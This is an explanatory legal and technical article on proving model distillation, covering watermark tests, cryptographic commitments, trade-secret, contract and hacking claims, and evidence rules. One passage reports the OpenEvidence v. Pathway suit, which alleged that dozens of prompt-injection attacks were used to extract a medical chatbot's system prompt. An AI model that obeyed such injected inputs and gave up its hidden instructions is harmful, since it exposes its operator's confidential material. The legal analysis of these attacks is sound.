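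A keyed watermark avoids some of these problems but lets the accuser cheat in another way. Suppose Alder generates 1,000 random keys and ranks them by how well they match Brock's innocent model. If Alder then claims that it had been using the top-ranked key all along and that the other 999 are decoys, it gets a p-value of 0.001, and it could do this to any model.

Alder could also tamper with the reference answers. The gradient test is fair only if Alder produces the answers for the real key and the decoys in exactly the same way. If Alder told its model to imitate Brock's style only when using the real key, that key would probably rank first for reasons unrelated to the watermark.

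### Commitments, control models and a neutral tester

Alder can rule out some of this cheating by committing to its choices in advance. A cryptographic commitment is a short code that Alder computes from a file and publishes with a date. The code doesn't reveal the file, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches the code. Alder should commit to its watermark key before selling any text marked with it. Before querying Brock's model, Alder should also commit to the prompts, the number of answers, the threshold and the analysis software, so that it can't try twenty versions of the test and report only the best.

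A commitment doesn't stop Alder from choosing a bad key. Alder could look for one as bad as the worst in *Watermark Basins*, commit to it and wait for rivals to release models. This would be the watermark equivalent of the altered pictures. One remedy is for the software to derive the key from two random numbers, so that neither side can control the key. Alder commits to the first number, and a neutral body then supplies the second.

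Control models are the other protection against a bad key. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject the claim if the accuser's evidence incriminates them too. They warn that an accuser could study those models and design evidence that does not incriminate them, so the judge should limit how often anyone can bring a case or make doing so expensive. They also suggest that the judge create the test questions where the scheme allows.

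The most useful controls in Brock's case would resemble its model in every way except the alleged distillation. They might include other models built on the same base, models distilled from Cedar's model instead of Alder's, and a model trained on any public dataset that Brock blames for the result. Testing that last model would show whether the dataset could produce a hit as strong as the one Alder found.

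Testing control models can reveal a very bad key, but it can't confirm a very low error rate. Even if a test cleared 300 independent innocent models, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. Supporting a claim of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such models, far more than anyone is likely to assemble. To claim such a low rate, Alder has to rely on the key having been chosen at random, which is a good reason to let someone else help choose it.

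Outsiders also need a way to repeat the test without Alder publishing the key, since anyone with the key could forge the watermark or work out how to remove it. Alder could give the key in confidence to a neutral tester, who would check it against the commitment. The tester would then supervise the generation of the reference answers and query Brock's model through an ordinary account, so that Alder couldn't invent the replies and Brock couldn't prepare special ones.

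Brock's expert could repeat the final step without seeing the key. In *Watermark Basins*, the compressed gradients for all 1,000 keys take up only about 31 megabytes. The tester could give the expert that file with the keys numbered in random order, and reveal the real key's number only after the expert had scored Brock's answers against every key. Brock could then check the ranking but would still have to trust the tester about how the reference answers were made. This would not settle whether a court would admit the result.

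None of these precautions would catch an accuser that put its own marked answers on a public website under a false name and waited for a rival to download them. The key would be genuine, the controls would pass and the test would correctly show that Brock had trained on Alder's text. Brock's best defence would be a record of where and when it got its data.

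## Legal claims and the proof of intent

Even if a neutral tester confirms that Brock's model learned from Alder's text, Alder can't simply sue for distillation, because US law has no established claim of that kind. It would have to use older claims for broken promises, stolen secrets, hacking, copying or lies. No reported US lawsuit seems to have had the distillation of a language model as its main complaint, and *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, says that no published decision directly addresses the issue. The nearest cases involve scraped insurance quotes, a medical chatbot's hidden instructions and copied summaries of court rulings.

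The table shows what Alder would have to prove about Brock for each claim.

| Claim | State of mind | Which of the five facts |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | None | Collection, attribution, lack of permission and harm, plus use in training if Alder relies on the ban on training |
| Inducing a reseller's breach | Brock knew of the contract and meant to cause the breach | Collection, attribution, knowledge and harm |
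| Trade-secret misappropriation | Brock knew, or had reason to know, that the means were improper | Collection, attribution and knowledge, plus consequence for most damages |
| Unauthorised computer access | Brock intentionally got in without authorisation | Collection, attribution, lack of permission and at least $5,000 of loss |
| Copyright infringement | None, but wilfulness can raise damages | Copying of protected text, attribution and lack of permission |
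| Bypassing a digital lock | None for basic civil liability | Collection through the bypass, attribution and lack of permission |
| Fraud | Brock knew its statement was false and meant Alder to rely on it | Collection, attribution, knowledge and harm |

### Broken terms of service

Breach of contract is probably Alder's simplest claim, because it doesn't depend on what Brock knew or intended. Alder must show that there was a binding agreement in which each side gave something, that it was ready to perform its own part, that Brock breached the agreement, and that the breach caused harm. A company that clicks "I agree" when it opens an account has normally made such an agreement, whether or not anyone there read the terms. Terms are much harder to enforce if they are behind a link and users never have to accept them.

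The evidence Alder needs depends on which term Brock broke. To enforce a ban on training competing models, Alder must prove that Brock trained on the answers. But Brock breaks a ban on automated extraction, or on use from a blocked country, as soon as it collects the answers, so Alder could prove that breach from logs and account records alone.

If Brock bought the answers from a reseller, it may never have accepted Alder's terms. Alder could sue the reseller, or try to show that the reseller was acting as Brock's agent. It could also sue Brock for inducing the reseller to break its contract, but that claim would again depend on what Brock knew.

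The two sides may also disagree about what their agreement prohibits. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* describes a suit by Fastcase, which had licensed its data to the legal AI company Alexi and accused Alexi of using it to build a rival product. Alexi replied that the licence was never meant to stop it from using the data as source material for its AI. Brock could similarly argue that its model doesn't "compete" with Alder's.

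Harm is also hard to prove, because somebody paid Alder for the answers. Alder's real loss would be the customers who left for Brock's model, and to prove that loss, Alder needs the fifth fact, consequence.

### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

Brock might argue that the Copyright Act overrides Alder's ban. The Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Federal courts disagree about what this means for a promise not to copy. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced such a promise, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. But in 2022 the Second Circuit refused to let the lyrics website Genius enforce its terms against Google, which had allegedly copied lyrics that Genius didn't own. A California judge took a similar view in 2024, when X sued Bright Data for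 scraping its users' posts.

Alder's position resembles that of Genius and X, because its terms give customers ownership of the answers. Its best reply is that the terms let customers copy and publish the answers freely and forbid only using them to build a rival model, whereas copyright gives nobody a general right to forbid competition. Training involves copying, though, so a court could reject the distinction between restricting a purpose and restricting copying. Alder's bans on false identities and on access from blocked countries look safer, because they concern who may use the service.

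### Whether answers can be a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out. The owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Alder's weights clearly qualify, but an answer it has sold to a customer almost certainly doesn't, because the customer owns the answer and may post it online.

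Alder would therefore have to claim something larger than a single answer. It could claim the reasoning traces it hides from customers, although a trace that Brock had the model invent for a finished answer may not be the hidden one. It could also claim the model's abilities as a whole, arguing that it released them only through controlled access and that Brock took them piece by piece.

Compulife v. Newman is the best precedent for that theory. Compulife keeps an encrypted database of life-insurance rates and lets anyone look up quotes on a public website. Its rivals hired someone whose bot collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, then used the data to produce quotes on their own sites. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the rivals could have stolen a secret even though every quote was public, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human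 practicably could". Proskauer's *Court Rules That Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* reports that, after a second trial, the same court upheld a judgment against them in August 2024 and sent a copyright claim about Compulife's code back to the lower court.

The website had no user agreement when the bot ran, so the claim didn't depend on a contract. Winston & Strawn's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Scraping Publicly Available Data May Constitute Trade Secret* adds that someone who acquires a secret by improper means can be liable for using it even if they owed the owner no earlier duty. Both points would help Alder against a company that never accepted its terms.

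Compulife's database differs from Alder's model in that it existed before anyone scraped it, and each quote was a piece of it. Alder's model generates each answer on request, and no number of answers adds up to the weights. The court could ask how much of the database the rivals had taken, but nobody can say what share of a model's abilities two million answers represent. The 2024 ruling was also deliberately narrow. The court accepted that scraping can be legitimate and stressed that these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their bot work.

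Other courts may not follow the 2020 decision. *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that it inverts the reasoning of hiQ v. LinkedIn, a leading case on scraping public data.

### Reverse engineering or improper means

Even if Alder has a secret, Brock is liable only if it acquired the secret by improper means, or used or disclosed it without consent in circumstances the Act covers. The Act lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper means. It expressly exempts reverse engineering, so a company may buy a rival's product, take it apart and use what it learns. Brock would say it did the same with Alder's model by paying for access and studying the replies.

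Camilla Hrdy, a law professor writing for Rutgers, asks whether courts will treat strategic prompting as lawful reverse engineering or as improper means, like flying over an unfinished factory to see what is inside. She also asks whether terms of use can turn lawful reverse engineering into improper means. Some courts in trade-secret cases have held that knowingly breaking the terms is improper by definition, but the question is still open for AI models.

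A developer that queried Alder openly from a permitted country would have a decent reverse-engineering defence. One that used hundreds of false identities would have a much weaker one, because misrepresentation is one of the listed improper means. Lying wouldn't be enough by itself, however, because Brock can't have stolen a secret if the answers were never secret.

OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical could have resolved some of these questions. Both companies make chatbots for doctors. In February 2025 OpenEvidence sued in Massachusetts, alleging that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions) to extract OpenEvidence's trade secrets and build a copycat product. The secret in question was OpenEvidence's system prompt, so the case concerned extraction rather than distillation.

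Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had neither identified a trade secret nor alleged that Pathway obtained one. Pathway said the complaint rested on a single 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot replied that the questions were outside its scope. It argued that an attempt to acquire a secret isn't misappropriation. Pathway also argued that prompting a public chatbot is lawful reverse engineering, which JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* describes as a potentially strong defence.

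OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway ended before a judge decided whether prompt injection is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. In August 2025 OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims and kept its contract claim, which left the question open, as Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models Amid Prompt-Injection, Model Extraction* points out. It dropped the rest of the suit in October because Doximity, which it was also suing, had bought Pathway, but it kept the right to sue again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that it planned to pursue the allegations in its case against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). The Doximity case was still active in November 2025,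 when two rivals accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to harass competitors, as Law360 reported. No reported ruling in that case seems to have resolved the question since.

### Unauthorised access to a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. It doesn't matter what Brock did with the information, so Alder wouldn't have to prove that Brock trained a model on it.

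Courts read this law narrowly because it also imposes criminal penalties. In hiQ v. LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit found that the law probably doesn't cover web pages that anyone can read without logging in. Alder's API requires an account, so Alder has a better argument than LinkedIn had. But the same court held in Facebook v. Power Ventures that breaking a website's terms isn't enough by itself. Power lost because it carried on after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. If Alder suspects Brock, it should send Brock a letter telling it to stop, as well as banning the accounts.

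Alder would also need to show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Under the Act, loss includes the cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, which might cover Alder's investigation. Pathway argued that the cost of blocking a competitor's accounts doesn't count, citing a Supreme Court opinion that ties "loss" to technological harm such as corrupted files.

Someone who scrapes a website can defeat a hacking claim and still lose a claim for breach of contract. In 2022 the trial judge in the hiQ case found that the company had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

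### Copyright and digital locks

Copyright law offers a weak claim against distillation. US law requires a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself has no copyright, and if it did, Alder's terms would give the rights to the customer. Copyright also protects the words of a text, not the abilities used to write it. Sarah Tishler, a partner at Beck Reed Riden, similarly told the New York Times that distillation is an effort to copy how a system behaves, not to reproduce its text verbatim, as quoted in her firm's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*.

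The facts of Thomson Reuters v. Ross closely resemble distillation. Ross wanted to build an AI legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. It hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court rulings. LegalEase and its subcontractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries that Westlaw's editors write. Thomson Reuters sued for copyright infringement and for interference with contract.

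In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the trial judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, and the Third Circuit upheld the ruling in September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. The judge also rejected Ross's claim of fair use, the defence that permits some unlicensed copying, because Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose highly similar to Thomson Reuters's and hoped to compete with it directly.

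That reasoning would count against a distiller who copied protected text to build a direct rival. But human editors wrote the headnotes, so the ruling doesn't give Alder copyright in its model's answers. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court also stressed that this was not a generative AI case.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act separately forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Alder might argue that Brock did this by using deceptive prompts to extract hidden reasoning from Alder's model. Alder would first have to identify a copyrighted work that the measure protected, which is difficult if the reasoning has no human author. Pathway also pointed to a 2024 Copyright Office report that found adversarial prompts technically indistinguishable from ordinary ones and therefore not circumvention.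 It also cited a Massachusetts decision that logging in with a valid password is not circumvention, even without permission.

Website owners have had similar trouble. According to Sookman, a New York judge held in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* in December 2025 that OpenAI had not broken this law by ignoring robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask crawlers to stay away.

### Fraud and unfair competition

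If Brock gave a false name or location to open its accounts, Alder could sue for fraud. Alder would have to prove that Brock knowingly made a false statement about something important and meant Alder to rely on it, and that Alder reasonably did so and was harmed as a result. Sign-up records could prove that Brock made the statement, and a policy of refusing customers in Brock's country would help to prove reliance. Alder wouldn't need to prove that Brock trained a model on its outputs, but without that proof it may have little harm to claim beyond the cost of the investigation.

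State unfair-competition laws are broader and vary more. OpenEvidence, for example, relied on a Massachusetts law that prohibits unfair or deceptive conduct between businesses. Copyright law may override such a claim if it amounts to a complaint about copying, so Alder should base its claim on the deception.

### How a court can infer intent

Knowledge matters even where Alder could win without proving it. For example, a court can award extra damages for wilful and malicious theft of trade secrets, as JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) explains. Companies seldom admit that they meant to break the rules, so courts usually infer intent from what people did.

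Acceptance of the terms is the most basic sign of intent, but a fairly weak one, because it shows only that someone at Brock had the chance to read the ban. Few engineers read terms of service, and one who did could honestly have thought that a model for a niche task didn't compete with Alder's. An email in which Brock's lawyers discussed the ban before the campaign would be far better evidence.

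False identities suggest that somebody expected Alder to refuse access. OpenEvidence alleges that senior Doximity executives posed as physicians to get into its chatbot, according to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*. Pathway gave a more innocent explanation, saying that its chief medical officer had signed up with a real name and email address and, as a Canadian, had no US provider number to give. It also said that OpenEvidence's own engineering lead had posed as a credentialed physician to try Pathway's product, and that this was normal practice for evaluating competitors. That explanation could account for one false field on a form but not for several hundred invented customers, although a reseller may have invented them.

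Returning after a ban makes a stronger case, because Alder has now refused permission, but the person who returns must know about the ban. A reseller may replace banned accounts automatically without telling its customers, and an automated ban may give no reason. If Alder writes to Brock, describes the conduct and tells it to stop, Brock can hardly use either excuse for what it does afterwards.

Some prompts have little use except to produce training data. Anthropic, for example, traced prompts to DeepSeek that asked for the reasoning behind finished answers. The usual innocent explanation is validation, in which a developer checks its own model's answers against a stronger model's. Elon Musk gave this explanation in court in 2026, during his suit against OpenAI over a different matter. He admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and said it was standard practice to use other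 AIs "to validate your AI". As Beck Reed Riden point out, validation can look much like distillation, so an accuser has to show that the answers went into training. The best evidence would be a training file at Brock that contains them.

Evidence linking a request to a member of staff, such as an engineer's username in the request, helps to prove who sent it but not why. The engineer might have been comparing models for a report or working on a personal project.

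Internal messages can reveal purpose directly, but some are ambiguous. "Get as many traces as we can before they ban us" would be very hard to explain innocently, but "We need more Alder data" could refer to benchmark results. Dates matter too. If messages sent after the release show Brock's staff working out that a purchased dataset came from Alder, they don't prove that the staff knew this when they trained on it.

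Several signs together can be much more convincing than any one of them. Suppose Brock receives Alder's letter on Monday, and by Friday new accounts under false names are sending the same template from Brock's offices. Brock would need an innocent explanation for the whole sequence. But one reseller could be responsible for false names, replaced accounts and hidden addresses, so they don't count as three separate proofs of intent.

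### What an employee knew and what the company knew

A company is generally responsible for what employees do as part of their jobs, and courts often treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge. Brock would normally be liable if an engineer collected Alder's answers because a manager asked for training data, but not if the engineer did so at home as a hobby.

xAI's suit against OpenAI shows how large the gap between employees and their company can be. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to take confidential information. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the suit, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI" but to eight former employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). The judge allowed xAI to refile, as Reuters'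 *Federal judge dismisses xAI trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026) reports.

Alder could face the same objection if its only link to Brock is the usernames of three engineers. It would need evidence that the company was involved, such as a Brock payment card, a manager's approval or the answers in Brock's shared storage. A watermark in the model Brock sells would also help, because a hobbyist's data is unlikely to be used to train that model. But the watermark wouldn't prove that the people who approved the training run knew where the data came from.

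Brock can't necessarily protect itself by failing to ask where its data came from. Trade-secret law covers people who had reason to know that a secret came from improper means. In patent law, the Supreme Court treats defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. A Brock manager who bought a million Alder reasoning traces at a suspiciously low price and told staff not to ask about the source would have trouble denying knowledge under either test.

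Contractors raise a similar problem. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that it was responsible for what LegalEase and its subcontractor had done, so the Third Circuit didn't have to decide the question. Brock would probably dispute responsibility if an independent reseller had collected the answers for several customers.

A company's connection to the distillation can be even weaker. Beck Reed Riden imagines a startup that builds on an open model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it from someone else's. The startup had no reason to know at first, but it is unclear what it must do once the accusation becomes public, or how much it should have checked beforehand.

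### Claims in Europe and China

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive defines a secret much as US law does, so Alder would again struggle to show that answers it sells are secret. But the directive is clearer about contracts. It permits people to study and test a product, but its preamble says reverse engineering is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed". That favours a provider whose terms forbid extraction.

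Under the operative text, however, the exception for people under a contractual duty arguably applies only to products in their possession, not to ones available to the public. Brock would argue that Alder's model is available to the public because anyone can sign up for it. The EU's Software Directive also voids contract terms that stop a lawful user from observing and testing how a program works. A court would have to decide whether collecting two million answers counts as testing a program.

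The EU directive also forbids acquiring secrets in ways contrary to honest commercial practices, which could include using false accounts. It applies to later users who knew or should have known of the wrongdoing. An owner can seek to stop the sale of goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret, but would need evidence of that benefit. It is debatable whether a model offered online counts as "goods".

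China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law also protects trade secrets against fraud, hacking and other improper means. A revision that took effect in October 2025 bars businesses from using fraud, or getting around technical protections, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms that business and disrupts competition. Alder wouldn't have to prove that the data was secret, so this rule may suit a case about false accounts better than a trade-secret claim would. Brock could still argue that Alder didn't "hold" answers that its model had not yet written.

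In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling that protected a trained model from copying. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had trained the model to turn users' pictures into comic-style images, and the courts found that Yiruike, which runs the camera app B612, had copied the model's structure and parameters. They relied on the law's general clause on good faith and business ethics, and treated the trained model as a competitive interest worth protecting.

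The Douyin ruling is more useful against someone who steals weights than against a distiller, because the distiller's student model has its own weights. But the court protected Douyin because of the work and money it had put into training, and a Chinese judge could extend that reasoning to a rival who gains the same advantage through mass querying.

If an American provider sues a Chinese developer, a Chinese court might be the only one that can readily enforce a judgment. US trade-secret law can apply to conduct abroad if an act in the United States furthered it, and queries to American servers might qualify. But so much of the conduct happens outside the country that a US court would find it very challenging to deal with, Tishler told the New York Times.

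### The double-standard objection

Critics of the distillation accusations say that AI developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking, so they cannot fairly complain when someone trains on their models' outputs. There is little doubt that developers did this. OpenAI is still fighting copyright suits over its training data. In 2025 a judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

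The objection is strong against a copyright claim. If training on copyrighted books can be fair use, training on uncopyrighted text can hardly be infringement. The accusers mostly avoid this problem by alleging breach of contract and deception instead. A distiller accepted the accuser's terms or lied to get around them, whereas many of the writers whose work the accusers used had no agreement with them.

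That reply is only partly convincing, because many websites also prohibited scraping in their terms or a robots.txt file. AI developers have benefited from courts' reluctance to enforce these restrictions, and a distiller can ask for the same treatment. The distiller's use of false identities is a better ground for distinguishing distillation from scraping, at least where the AI developer crawled openly.

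Another reply is that a distiller builds a direct substitute for the teacher, while a chatbot doesn't replace a novel. The Ross ruling supports this distinction. But news publishers and reference sites complain that chatbots do substitute for their work, so an AI company that uses the argument against Brock may have to answer it in its own copyright cases.

In court, Brock could try to raise the objection as the defence of unclean hands, which allows a judge to refuse an injunction to a claimant who has behaved badly. The misconduct normally has to be closely connected to the claim, so Alder's use of pirated novels probably wouldn't count. Evidence that Alder had distilled Cedar's model under false names would be more relevant, but might still not be enough.

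The objection may help Brock most on intent. If American developers routinely train on one another's outputs, as Musk's testimony suggests some do, Brock's staff could more plausibly say that they thought the industry tolerated the practice. They would have trouble saying so after a letter from Alder telling them to stop.

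## Preserving logs, presenting expert tests and obtaining the accused developer's records

When Alder writes to Brock telling it to stop, both companies can expect a lawsuit, and a company that expects one in the United States must keep the relevant records. Alder's duty probably starts earlier, when its investigators begin preparing a case. Some of the best evidence may already be gone by then, because providers routinely delete old logs and retire old models.

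### What the accuser should record

For each request, Alder should keep the prompt, any system prompt, the sampling settings and the exact answer, along with the time, account, API key and IP address. It should store the answer as tokens as well as text, because a watermark test scores tokens. It should also store the text it sent separately from any hidden reasoning, because Brock could have trained only on the text it received.

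Alder also needs to know which version of its terms the account had accepted, which watermark key was in use and which model answered, because one product name can cover several models over a year. The gradient test in *Watermark Basins* requires fresh answers from the teacher under 999 decoy keys, so Alder must also keep the March model's weights and sampling software. If it deletes them when it retires the model, no expert can run the test properly at a trial two years later.

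Alder could easily forget to keep a random sample of ordinary traffic. If it keeps only the logs of accounts its classifier flagged, Brock's expert can't check how many honest customers send similar prompts. A similar problem came up when newspapers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. A proposed order filed in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) addressed the possibility that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would delete their chats, which might make the remaining chats unrepresentative.

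### Showing that nobody changed the log

A cryptographic commitment uses a short code called a hash, and changing one comma in a file produces a completely different hash. If Alder hashes a record in March and the copy it brings to court has the same hash, the record hasn't changed since March.

Alder could cheat by altering the record and hashing it again, so somebody else needs to hold the original hash. Timestamping services do this by signing a hash together with the time they received it. Alder can send them a single hash, called the root, for a whole hour's records. To make it, Alder pairs up the records' hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. To prove later that one record belonged to a batch of a million, Alder reveals that record and about 20 other hashes (640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes), because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

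This method suits a company with privacy obligations. Alder doesn't have to show anyone the other customers' prompts, and it can delete those prompts without invalidating the proof. It should add a random number to each record before hashing it, so that nobody can test guesses about what a short prompt contained.

A timestamp doesn't show that the record was accurate when it was made. If Alder's software recorded the wrong account number in March, the hash will still match. Alder could also have invented the requests, although it would have had to plan the fraud months before Brock released its model.

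Whenever someone exports or copies a record, Alder should note who did it, when, and where the copy went. It should check the hash after every transfer. Experts should work on copies, and the investigators building the case should not be able to edit the original log.

### Promises to delete

Keeping everything would be safest for a lawsuit, but it would break promises that Alder has made to its customers. OpenAI faced this conflict in the newspapers' case. In May 2025 the magistrate judge ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). OpenAI (2025) objected that the order disregarded its users' privacy decisions. The district judge left the order in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). That October, the *Stipulation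 and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the continuing duty, with some exceptions.

OpenAI told customers that the order did not affect API users with zero-retention agreements, whose prompts and answers it never stored. Such an agreement would help a distiller, because Alder would have no text to compare with Brock's training data. Alder could refuse zero retention to customers whose identity it hasn't checked, or write an exception for suspected misuse into the contract.

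Alder could instead delete each answer and keep only a hash of it, made with a secret key so that outsiders can't test guesses. If Alder later obtains Brock's training files, it can hash the answers in them and look for matches. An answer won't match if Brock has changed even one character. A customer could reasonably object that a hash linked to its account is a retained record, so Alder should disclose the practice in the contract.

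Suing can also expose customers' conversations. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed (eWeek, *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) objected again, calling the conversations private. Brock could likewise ask for a sample of Alder's traffic to test whether the template in Alder's complaint is as unusual as Alder claims.

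### From one answer to an exhibit

Suppose account 0417, one of the 600, sends Alder's model a geometry problem at 09:12:31 on 14 March and receives an 800-word solution. Alder's system writes a record, and at 10:00 an outside service timestamps the root that covers it. In August a technician copies the record onto an encrypted drive and confirms that the hashes match.

Before a jury can see the record, Alder has to authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what Alder says it is (Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence). This is a low bar, but meeting it used to require a witness in court. Since December 2017, a qualified person can instead certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate records (Rule 902(13)), or that a digital copy matches its original, usually because the hashes match (Rule 902(14)). *How Two New Rules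 for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* (2016) gives an example very like Alder's log, a web server's log of a hacker's IP address.

Alder's logging engineer and the technician therefore sign separate certificates. Alder gives Brock written notice and a chance to inspect the record. If Brock doesn't dispute the process, neither witness has to testify about authenticity.

Brock can still object that the record is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. That objection fails for the time and the IP address because a machine recorded them, and hearsay rules apply only to people's statements. It also fails for the geometry solution because Alder is offering it only to prove that Alder sent those words.

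Details that a customer typed are harder to admit as evidence. Rule 803(6) admits business records that someone with knowledge made at or near the time, as a regular practice of the business, unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Facebook's business records could show which accounts had exchanged messages and when. The content of the chats did not qualify, because Facebook neither checked it nor relied on it. Alder can similarly use its records to prove that somebody registered account 0417 under the name M. Ortiz, but not that M. Ortiz exists.

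*Browne* also shows how to connect an account under a false name to a real user. The defendant had told police that the account was his, the victims had met him, and the phone used to contact them was at his home. Alder would need similar evidence, such as the reseller's customer list or testimony from a Brock engineer.

A spreadsheet that Alder's investigators made for the lawsuit isn't a regular business record, so Alder should offer the raw logs. Two million exchanges are too many to read in court, but Rule 1006 allows a summary if Brock can examine the originals. The exhibit itself proves that account 0417 collected one 800-word answer. Finding the same text in Brock's training files would be far more damaging to Brock.

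### The watermark test under Rule 702

Expert testimony has to meet a higher standard than a log entry. Under Rule 702, Alder must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, its expert's testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested factors for judges to consider, none of them decisive alone: whether the method can be and has been tested, its error rate, the standards for using it, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, and whether the field accepts it.

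The gradient test does well on testability because *Watermark Basins* defines innocence precisely. Brock's expert can run the test on models that nobody trained on Alder's text and check whether the real key ranks first more often than it should.

The test also has a known error rate, but Brock would point out that the advertised 0.1% is an average over many possible keys. In one control experiment, the test flagged none of 50 student models that had learned only from unmarked text. This result is encouraging but still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%. Alder should therefore bring results for its own key.

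Publication and acceptance are weaker points. Several research groups have published evidence since 2024 that watermarks pass to student models. The gradient test is much newer and comes from one company's researchers. No professional body seems to have set a standard for such tests, and many of the people qualified to run them work for companies with an interest in the outcome. Successful replication by an independent laboratory would help Alder more than another experiment of its own.

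Brock could also argue that experiments on small student models, each trained on one subject, don't apply to its much larger model. This is a fair criticism, but most of the differences would lead to missed distillation rather than a false finding against an innocent developer. A judge could therefore reasonably admit a positive result and still doubt that a negative result clears Brock.

Alder's expert should testify only about use in training and leave collection and knowledge to other evidence. Brock's expert would need the key to check the work fully, and a court could allow access under an order that keeps the key secret.

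### The behavioural test under Rule 702

The reference-based test by Rawat and colleagues is also testable, but its high rate of false detections with unfamiliar teachers would be a serious problem in court. A judge could reasonably exclude an opinion that Brock distilled Alder's model if the opinion rested on this test alone.

SCOUT, the grammar-based method, made fewer mistakes but has been tested only narrowly. Brock's lawyers could also quote Kuditipudi and colleagues, who call methods based on similar outputs heuristic and "not always reliable".

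A narrower opinion is more likely to be admitted. The expert could say that, of ten candidates, Alder's model was the closest to Brock's on maths problems, and tell the jury how often the method identifies the wrong teacher. The judge might still exclude this under Rule 403 if jurors were likely to take "closest" to mean "copied". The official note to the 2023 version of Rule 702 also warns forensic experts against claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective and could be wrong. That warning is relevant here because choosing the candidates and reference model involves a lot of judgment.

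### Machine results without an expert

Both tests use AI models as instruments. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin says experts must already show that such tools are reliable, but he sees a gap when a witness who isn't an expert reports what an AI system concluded (article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). For example, Alder might have a support engineer testify that its classifier rated account 0417 as 97% likely to be extracting training data.

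Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying Rule 702's requirements to machine results that a party offers without an expert. The judiciary published a draft for comment in August 2025. The committee responsible for it decided in May 2026 not to proceed for now, as its chair explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. A more senior committee sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

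Rule 707 is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that it was more than three years away at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rulemaking project.

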